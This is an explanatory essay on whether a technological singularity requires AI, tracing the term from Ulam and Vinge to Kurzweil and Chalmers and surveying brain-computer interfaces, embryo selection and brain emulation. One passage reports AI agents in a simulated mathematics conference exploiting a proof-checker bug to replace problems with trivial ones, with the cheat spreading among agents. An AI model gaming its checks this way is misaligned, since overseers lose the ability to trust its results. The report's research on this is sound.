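# Does a singularity require artificial intelligence, or is it a broader change in life and intelligence?

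## What the word singularity has meant

In writing about the future, a singularity is a change in the pace or kind of history so great that earlier models of human affairs stop working. Most people now encounter the word in connection with artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines, mostly computer programs, that do things we would consider intelligent if a person did them. In the usual story, these machines become more intelligent than their makers, improve themselves, and advance science and the economy faster than anyone can follow. The word is older than that story, and writers have also used it for rapid technical change of any sort, for the arrival of superior minds by any means, and for a merging of people with their computers. Whether a singularity requires AI depends a good deal on which of these a writer means.

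### From mathematics to history

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function (a rule that turns one number into another) becomes infinite, has no value, or is irregular in some other way. A simple example is 1/x, which equals 1 at x = 1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. Physicists adopted the word for places such as the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give infinite values and no longer describe what happens.

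When the metaphor is applied to history, time takes the place of x, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the function that breaks down is the rate of progress. Steep growth alone doesn't cause such a breakdown. Savings at compound interest grow exponentially, doubling at equal intervals, but they are still finite on any given date. A quantity has a singularity in the strict sense if it grows in proportion to the square of its size, so that dx/dt = kx², where x now stands for the size. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, the next two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), which reaches infinity at the finite date T. This is called hyperbolic growth. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, fitting such a curve to history shows only that the process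 behind it must change before T.

The earliest known use of the word for human history comes from two mathematicians. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of a friend who had helped to found game theory and modern computing, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. Ulam gives the conversation only one sentence, without a date, and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. He does not mention superhuman minds, though von Neumann spent his last years on a mathematical theory of automata and organisms and had as much reason as anyone to bring up thinking machines.

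A page later, Ulam remarks that von Neumann's huge knowledge of ancient history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation relies on a function's smoothness to extend it beyond the region where it is first known, and it cannot pass through a singular point. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but they fit together, because someone who forecasts by extending past trends cannot see beyond a singularity.

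### Vinge and Kurzweil

The mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge brought superior minds into the definition. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In that piece, he predicted that humans would soon create "intelligences greater than our own", and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole. Klainerman (2026) quotes the passage in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and adds that such an intelligence means a superintelligent AI, but the quoted words don't specify what the intelligences are made of or how they come about.

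Ten years later, Vinge set out the idea at length for a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the change would come when technology created entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he counted computers as only one of four ways to get there. To explain why minds should matter more than gadgets, he compared humans with other animals. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests changes in the world itself. Humans can run what-ifs in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Entities that ran such simulations much faster still would be ahead of humans roughly as humans are ahead of other animals, and they would presumably use the advantage to make even more intelligent entities in less time. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

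Vinge knew that he was using the word differently from von Neumann. He quotes Ulam's sentence and comments that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of "normal progress", whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he writes, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also describes what might happen if the Singularity never came. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Signal processing would become superb, but nothing would ever "wake up". He writes that people would probably call this a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

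The disagreement is substantive, because the two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. If cheap energy, long life and automated factories changed daily life beyond recognition over a century, while the best minds remained ordinary human ones, human affairs in their familiar form would have ended. That would meet the description in Ulam's memoir, but it would not be a singularity under Vinge's definition.

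The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public with his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*. His formal definition is closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's essay. The opening chapter, reproduced by The Kurzweil Library, defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". That definition does not mention intelligence, but the forecast around it is mainly about intelligence. Kurzweil expects nonbiological intelligence to match human intelligence and then far exceed it, with tiny robots in people's bodies and brains. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with what they built. The archived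 encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* quotes him as saying that earlier advances in computing "will not represent the Singularity" because they do not yet bring a profound expansion of intelligence.

Kurzweil's curve is exponential, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense. He places the present near the curve's "knee", where it seems to turn from flat to steep, but an exponential has no knee either. Where the bend appears depends on the scale of the axes. His Singularity is a period rather than a moment, and he uses the mathematical term as a metaphor.

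### Three senses that run together

By 2007, people were mixing up the different meanings of "singularity," so Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group concerned with the safety of smarter-than-human AI.

*Accelerating change* is the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In its strong form, the change follows smooth curves that forecasters can use to predict when particular inventions will arrive. An *intelligence explosion* is a runaway process in which intelligent beings make more intelligent ones, which make still more intelligent ones. The strong form requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, just as each splitting atom in a nuclear bomb must split more than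 one other. The third sense, which Yudkowsky calls the *event horizon* after the boundary around a black hole from which no signal returns, is a limit on prediction. In its strong form, the future after greater-than-human intelligence is completely unpredictable, because one would have to be as clever as a superior mind to know what it would do.

Yudkowsky's main observation is that the three claims support one another in their modest versions but conflict in their strong ones. For example, someone might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a forecast for 2099. Making such a forecast at all contradicts the horizon claim, and assuming that progress would keep its old pace after faster minds took charge of it contradicts the explosion claim.

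The strong horizon claim is the least convincing of them. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, arguing that no one could predict its moves without playing at its level. But a beginner who cannot predict any of the moves can still be confident that the machine will win. Vinge, too, was less strict than his image of the black hole suggests. He said that things beyond the point are "completely unknowable", in a remark quoted in Elon University's profile of him, but his 1993 essay discusses immortality, the treatment of unaltered humans and the nature of strongly superhuman minds. A horizon of this kind is better understood as a point beyond which predictions become much less detailed.

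Some writers use the word even more loosely, for any radical upheaval caused by a new technology. The usual example is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with tiny machines. It could make almost every manufactured thing cheap without producing a mind any better than those of the engineers who designed it. This could count as accelerating change, but it would involve no intelligence explosion, and Vinge would have classed it as technical riches.

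Sam Altman's public statements show how easily speakers slide between senses of the word. In June 2025 the OpenAI CEO wrote, as Klainerman notes, that the world was "past the event horizon". In July 2026 he said that "we're now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains as the point where the technology can improve itself. This is the intelligence explosion sense. In December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", which *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) explains as AI that outruns human control and comprehension, the horizon sense. If the word had a single meaning, he would have said the singularity had arrived and later that it was still to come.

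Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund audience in October that the singularity had begun. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) reprints the speech, in which the chief implication he drew was that science as a whole would speed up. His usage therefore leans towards accelerating change, although he quotes Vinge on greater-than-human intelligence in support. The founders of the payments firm Stripe dated the start to 1 January 2026, but conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe's figures, in *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), concern businesses: new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the number of companies incorporating through one of its services more than doubled.

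### What it would mean to require AI

"Requires" is also ambiguous. Someone who asks whether a singularity requires AI may be asking whether AI is part of the meaning, whether it is a necessary cause, or whether it is only the most likely cause. For a forest fire, trees are part of the definition, while oxygen is necessary but not part of the definition. People start most forest fires in many countries, but lightning can also start them.

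The meaning of "singularity" depends on how people use the word, and that use has shifted. Neither Ulam's sentence nor Vinge's essay makes AI part of the definition. Kahn, however, describes the singularity as a turning point when AI drives technological change faster than humans can keep up. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for a social-science handbook, defines it as the turn that follows when AI systems reach human level and go on to develop superintelligent ones. Definitions like these make AI a requirement. But Müller also lists other possible paths to superintelligence, including biological ones and networks of people, so his definition excludes outcomes he considers possible.

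Whether AI is a necessary cause is a question of fact, and one workable alternative would show that it is not. Judging whether AI is the most likely cause requires comparing how fast each route could advance and what obstacles it faces, and the answer can change from decade to decade. A person can consistently believe that other routes exist and that AI will produce a singularity long before they do. In 1993, Vinge thought that intelligence amplification, which raises human abilities through tools, interfaces or biology, was probably the easier route.

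Writers on the subject take four broad positions. Some see the singularity as an event in machine intelligence, a view that goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a clever enough machine could design cleverer ones. Others would count any route to greater-than-human intelligence, whether through computers, improved brains or networks. A third group takes a longer view of evolution and sees the singularity as one more leap in a series that includes the first cells and the first languages. A fourth expects the next leap to be social, with people and machines joining into larger thinking societies.

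Much of the argument among them concerns *substrate*, the physical stuff in which a living or thinking process runs, such as cells or silicon chips. "Artificial" describes a thing's origin, meaning that somebody made it and it did not evolve, while "non-carbon" describes its composition. The two are easy to confuse because a computer is both and a human brain is neither, but a thing can be one without the other. Clark mentions viruses that researchers have designed from scratch with the help of AI, which are artificial but made of ordinary carbon compounds. Life that evolved on another planet from some other chemistry would be non-carbon without being artificial. A whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would, fits neither label neatly, since engineers would have made the copy and the chips, while evolution and one person's life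 would have produced the pattern running on them.

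## The case that the singularity is an event in machine intelligence

On the narrowest view, the singularity begins when machines become better than people at designing machines. This idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that machine thinking, once it had started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas; Muehlhauser, 2012). I. J. Good later developed this prediction into an argument.

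### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He needed only one more sentence to get from there to an intelligence explosion. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
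2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. People will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could do the same, and so could each of its successors.
6. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

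Good left steps 4 and 5 unstated, and the philosopher David Chalmers supplied them in *The Singularity* (2010). Step 5 is the first that does not follow from definition alone. Good's definition compares a machine with people, but people did not design the second machine in the series. Showing that the second machine can improve on itself requires the further premise that a more intelligent system is also a better designer, by a large enough margin to keep the process going.

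Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought that if engineers could build one at all, they could probably make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. Parents cannot have an ultraintelligent child by spending more.

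Good wrongly expected such a machine before the year 2000, but his argument itself contains no date. His guesses about its design were more accurate. He described a very large artificial neural network that would be fluent in ordinary language and learn partly from rewards and punishments. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought this condition too hopeful. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway", but that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

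### Chalmers's version and the extendible method

Chalmers set out the argument in steps so that a critic would have to say exactly which one was false. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades more. Each claim assumes there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

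Chalmers's main reason for expecting AI is that the brain appears to be a system of parts that obey physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence might be an extraordinary fluke. Any beings who asked the question would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolved elsewhere. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers took the objection seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

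The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an *extendible method*. This is a method of making intelligent systems, and people can easily improve the method so that it makes more intelligent ones. Programming is an example, since programmers can improve almost any program. Machine learning is another, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but improving the process wouldn't obviously create greater intelligence. "If we have better sex," Chalmers writes, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses." Intelligent people also don't make reproduction better at creating intelligence. Two brilliant engineers have children the same way as everyone else, and their engineering skill gives them no control over how a child's brain develops. Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might change this.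 He has a similar doubt about whole-brain emulation, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Emulations might still help by running faster than brains, or by giving researchers a brain they could safely experiment on.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough, since AI only has to surpass the best human minds. After that, the systems themselves would look for new methods.

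Improvements to human brains are hard to classify in this scheme. Chalmers lists genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational enhancement, computer implants, and surroundings with so much technology that they become part of a person's thinking. He stipulates that any system that thinks partly with non-biological parts counts as artificial. A person with a sufficiently powerful implant would therefore be AI+, although most people would call her a human being. He accepts that enhanced brains could find further enhancements and begin an intelligence explosion, but he suspects they would be only its first stage, because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may limit what anyone can add to it.

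The last step, to AI++, rests on a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's step 5 was missing this premise.

### What machines have that brains lack

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that should make machines good at this: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, perfect copying, and direct sharing of experience. All six grow as computers improve.

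Direct editing makes the method extendible, because a program is a text that another program can read, change and test. Genewein and colleagues compare an AI's code to genes. Human genes change so slowly that people have become more capable mainly through culture and the division of labour, whereas an AI could also rewrite its equivalent of genes. Klainerman describes two early examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the results, and AlphaEvolve, which has worked on algorithms for training its own underlying language model. He adds that neither comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Access to the code also doesn't guarantee an understanding of the system. Müller points out that even experts typically cannot tell which patterns a machine-learning system has picked up. Much of the editing must therefore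 proceed by trial and error, and can go only as fast as the tests allow.

Machines' ability to use more hardware supports Good's answer to Bowden. A skull limits the size of a brain, but a program can move to a larger computer or spread over several.

The later steps are expected "soon" because, if the designers of computers are themselves programs, each faster computer lets them do more work per calendar year. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since in principle either could happen without the other.

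A company with one good artificial researcher could run as many copies of it as its available computers allow. This matters because research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A company could probably start running about 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours if it took computers off other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones.

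Shared learning preserves these gains. When a human expert dies, students have to build the same skill from the beginning, but copies of an AI can pass on their stored experience, or even the internal settings they adjusted while learning, so each generation starts where the last one finished.

None of this speeds up physical processes. Factories still need time to make chips, and experiments on living things still have to wait for biological processes. Genewein and colleagues expect such delays to dampen any self-improvement.

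### Superintelligence measured against organisations

Step 4 has a gap because Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual, and individuals do not design advanced machines on their own. A system could be a better designer than any one engineer and still be worse than the team of thousands that built it. In that case, it could not yet improve on itself without help.

Genewein and colleagues use *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because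 they could otherwise build an ASI and let it solve the problem. The definition excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, but it allows a collective of millions of AI copies, so the "machine" in this version may be a kind of society.

The standard also makes the distance from AGI to ASI very long, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that society would cross it in one step. They place both on a continuous scale of intelligence, on which the human level is not a natural stopping point. The first AGI would already be superhuman at many tasks. Further progress could come from more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating agents, or AI that improves AI, all possibly advancing in parallel at different speeds. If progress continued to accelerate, people would experience a series of upheavals as breakthroughs arrived in one science or technology after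 another, rather than a single great change on the day AGI appeared.

They present this as a possibility, not a forecast. The potential bottlenecks they list include shortages of training data, rising costs and deliberate slowdown by governments. They also note that a system can improve itself only if there is a way to tell which changes are improvements, and nobody knows how to grade general ability above the human level. If the test were faulty, the system would get better at passing it without necessarily becoming more capable. They describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents. Some agents protested and organised a boycott but had no power to stop the cheating.

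### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The argument so far assumes that "more intelligent" has a definite meaning, which many researchers deny. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence, but the pattern need not hold in machines. Klainerman asks whether AlphaZero is more intelligent than the engineers who made it because it beats them at chess. In his view, the usual tests leave out choosing worthwhile goals, judging when to persist or give up, and above all inventing new concepts.

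Chalmers anticipated this objection and answered it by making the argument without the word "intelligence". The argument requires only some ability G that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming. Suppose people can create a system with δ times their own level of G, where δ is greater than 1. Suppose also that, for this system and its descendants, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the level of G that a system can create. Then the nth generation can reach at least δⁿ times the human level. If each generation improves by 10%, so that δ is 1.1, the 49th has more than a hundred times the human level of G. Another ability H, such as skill at science, will grow too if a high enough level of G always brings a high level of H.

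This rescues the form of the argument, but it leaves open whether the explosion would include the abilities people care about. Chalmers calls this a substantive open question, and thinks the link is more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. Klainerman's doubt about concepts amounts to a claim that G could rise a long way without bringing that particular H. Genewein and colleagues take a similar worry seriously. They think it highly unlikely that a model trained only on writings from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. But they argue that even if individual systems stalled near the human level for this reason, enough fast copies working together might still go far beyond it.

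Another difficulty is how to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to scales that agree with ordinary judgments about who is more intelligent than whom. Some recent models avoid the problem by tracking how efficiently an AI uses its computers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that such a model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence.

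### Diminishing returns

Even if everyone could measure an ability, its gains might shrink from one generation to the next. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then to 2.5% and so on, the ability would keep improving but level off about 21% above its starting point. The proportionality thesis rules out such shrinking gains, so it needs separate support.

Chalmers supports the thesis with an example. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This shows that a small advantage can have large effects, but it compares two people facing the same problem, whereas the thesis is about successive generations facing harder and harder problems. In his reply to critics, Chalmers says that the success of his arguments may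 depend largely on this issue, and regrets that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

His second defence does not depend on the thesis. A being that could achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be far more capable than any human organisation, even without using any idea beyond human reach. Speed and copying could therefore produce something close to superintelligence even if the quality of thought stopped improving.

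A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument by defining a superteacher as one who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Few people would accept that conclusion. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the capacity of the brain would eventually limit the gains. Defenders of Good have to explain why machine design is different. Their best answer is that machines have digital advantages, since no teacher can enlarge, copy or rewrite a pupil's brain.

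Those advantages make high returns more plausible but do not establish how high they are. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a mind gains by using its improvements to improve itself further. In the growth model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), software alone produces an explosion only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability are both greater than one, which Good's premises do not establish.

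### Enough, but perhaps not necessary

If the replies succeed, AI would be enough to produce a singularity, provided no defeater intervened. This would not show that a singularity requires AI, because "If there is AI, there will be superintelligence" is compatible with superintelligence arising in some other way.

The reasoning also depends little on machines as such. Good thought that early models might use DNA, and he joked that some whales, whose brains have about three times as many neurons as a human's, might already be ultraintelligent. Even an ultraintelligent whale would not start an intelligence explosion if it designed nothing. The argument requires a mind that can design better designers, and Chalmers accepts that an enhanced human brain might be one.

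The physicist Frank Tipler makes the stronger claim that AI is necessary. As Chalmers summarises the argument, physics requires the universe to end in a particular kind of collapse that only intelligent beings could bring about, and no carbon-based life could survive close to the end. Chalmers expects most physicists to question several of the premises. He adds that even if the premises were true, an intelligence that was neither artificial nor carbon-based would presumably do just as well.

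A more modest argument for AI is that it would far exceed present human intelligence sooner than other routes would. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that IQ scores and human culture are already improving, and that they would reach any level of intelligence if they continued for long enough. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That might take people beyond today's most intelligent humans, but not by as much as those humans exceed a mouse. He thinks cultural and economic development may be more powerful, but sees little reason to expect it to produce so large an increase within centuries. The case for AI here depends on how fast the other routes can go, which Good's argument doesn't cover.

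## The case that any route to greater-than-human intelligence would do

Good's argument applies equally to nerve cells and chips, and Vinge based his definition on the idea that the material doesn't matter. He thought humans outdo other animals, and superhuman entities would outdo humans, by testing plans faster, an advantage that does not depend on what a mind is made of. If a singularity required AI, two upheavals that changed the world equally would need different names merely because the minds behind them were made of different materials.

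### Vinge's four routes

Vinge thought science might reach greater-than-human intelligence in four ways. One was that engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. In 1993 people still disputed whether a machine could equal a human, but he thought that if one could, more intelligent ones would soon follow. Good had described the same route without the word "awake". The word makes little difference, because a machine that designed better machines would have the same effect on history whether or not it was conscious.

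Large computer networks and their users might also "wake up" as a single superhuman entity, without any one member having to be exceptional. Vinge thought the internet was the fastest-moving project of this kind.

A third possibility is that one person and a computer become so closely linked that the user can reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Vinge saw the beginnings of this in ordinary office equipment, guessing that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. That person would not count as a singularity, so superhuman intelligence has to be judged by what the person and computer can discover or design together rather than by test scores.

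Finally, biology might improve the human intellect itself. Vinge gives this route one sentence and does not say whether he means drugs, surgery or genes.

### Why amplification looked easier

Vinge used the term intelligence amplification for the network and interface routes, though biological improvement belongs with them because it also starts from people. He thought amplification would be easier than pure AI because, in his view, evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so an amplifier only has to add to something that works. The designer of an AI must first work out what humans are and then build a machine with all of those qualities. As a possible precedent, he mentioned the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an accessory to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. If so, a new form of life has already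 grown out of an older one at least once.

Notes that Vinge added to the essay in 2003 further support amplification. He says the strongest argument against a singularity is that people might have powerful enough computers but never learn to organise the parts into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that software effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a tenfold increase in power added one unit of effectiveness, a thousandfold increase would add only three. Amplification would avoid much of this problem because a brain is already organised.

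But AI developers have largely skipped the step Vinge thought was hardest, which was finding out how people think. They train large networks on data, often without being able to explain what the networks have learned. Amplifying human intelligence may require knowledge of how people think sooner. Vinge pointed out that a fast connection to the optic nerve would require a detailed understanding of how vision is wired.

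Another weakness is that a partnership with a machine amplifies a person's intelligence only while the person contributes something the machine lacks. A better machine can end that without any change in the person, as chess shows. Vinge suggested letting teams of humans and computers into tournaments, and his notes record that Good had proposed such teams in 1965 and that the world champion Garry Kasparov later developed the idea. For some years, a strong player with a program could beat the program alone, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

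Vinge had hoped to find amplification clearly safer than AI, because people could take part in the change themselves, but he ended up unsure. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, and a person with vastly greater abilities would still have those instincts. He thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign. That possibility is not very reassuring, since a machine without those instincts could still be indifferent to people. His worry about an elite is harder to dismiss, because it requires only ordinary human motives and unequal access to the technology.

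### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer. Vinge thought that even a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose from menus. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. He thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes.

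The devices of 2026 are closer to the lower figure. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card et al., 2026) describes a man who had lost most of his movement and clear speech to ALS. Electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech picked up signals, which a computer turned into text and cursor movements. According to Nature Asia, he used the system for more than 3,800 hours over almost two years and produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words per minute. He rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct. Even at 17 bits per word, enough to pick one word out of about 130,000, this would be only 16 bits per second.

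Neuralink had 21 people in its trials by January 2026, and its first product lets people with paralysis control computers and robotic limbs. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the usual rate for an able-bodied person with a mouse, so an implant needs only a low data rate to match one. Paradromics, a rival company, reports over 200 bits per second in *Think Fast*. That would be twice Vinge's lower figure, but it comes from pre-clinical tests, before any patient had the device. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used the implant to talk with her grandchildren on the phone.

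The company says it wants to "restore and enhance" human abilities, but so far these devices only restore them, by helping people who cannot speak or move to do some of what other people do with their mouths and hands. The devices mainly carry signals out of the brain. To make someone superhumanly intelligent, a link would have to bring useful thinking in, and 200 bits per second is still only one five-thousandth of Vinge's figure for the optic nerve. Vinge doubted that surgeons could add such a connection to an adult brain just by inserting a grid of receivers. He suggested putting the grid in place while an animal embryo's brain was forming, so that the brain could grow around it.

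Besides bandwidth, the interface route depends on what is at the other end of the link. A database would give a person quick recall. A system that can do original science might help far more, but most of the new intelligence would then be in the machine. The interface route could therefore succeed by becoming a version of the AI route in which a person is connected to the machine.

### Selecting and editing genes

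Genetic selection relies on in vitro fertilisation, which usually gives a couple several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and scores it by adding up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. By 2025, American companies including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were offering parents predictions of intelligence as well as of disease risk. Selection creates no new variants, so parents can choose only among the combinations already present in their embryos.

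Editing would remove that limit by changing the DNA itself. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had treated a baby's rare metabolic disease with a custom editing therapy that corrected a single fault in liver cells. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects, and nobody can yet safely edit an embryo in so many places.

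*Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) describes mice whose cortex, the outer layer of the brain, grew from human-derived cells. The researchers made the mice to study brain disease, so the work is at most distantly related to Vinge's embryo experiments.

Embryo selection and inherited editing are a long way from producing greater-than-human intelligence, and each round takes a human generation. Vinge's elite still looks most likely to appear first by this route, because embryo selection goes to parents who can pay for it, while implants currently go to people with severe disabilities.

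### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation, which Vinge does not list, is the most extreme application of his argument for amplification. If evolution has already solved the hardest problems, engineers could copy its solutions without fully understanding them.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how brain emulation would work. Researchers first record the activity of a living brain. After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under a microscope. AI software follows the nerve cells from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which cells connect to which. Programmers then build a model with that wiring, adjust it until its activity matches the recordings, and connect it to a real or simulated body.

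Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation reproduces what the brain does, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could copy the person's style and opinions. If someone asked it about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

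The largest complete connectome (a map of neurons and their connections) so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that it contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and came out of a ten-year partnership. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many. Costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

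Brain simulations are much larger than brain maps, because programmers can fill in unknown wiring with statistical guesses. Dueweke (2025) reported a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Others have run simplified models at close to the scale of the human brain. None of these simulations copies an individual's brain. The largest piece of mouse cortex that researchers have densely mapped is one cubic millimetre, so the Fugaku model cannot have the wiring of any particular mouse.

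In March 2026, the head of the start-up Eon Systems wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", which started a public dispute about how far a map of a brain is from a mind. A video showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how this worked. Touching virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons in a simplified model of the fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few of the model's output neurons and converts their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate a fly's movements, then move the legs. The company acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

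*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. This is a decisive objection to the video as evidence, although the brain model's internal activity might still be realistic. The piece also points out that Eon simulated none of the about 15,000 nerve cord neurons that a real fly uses to turn commands into steps.

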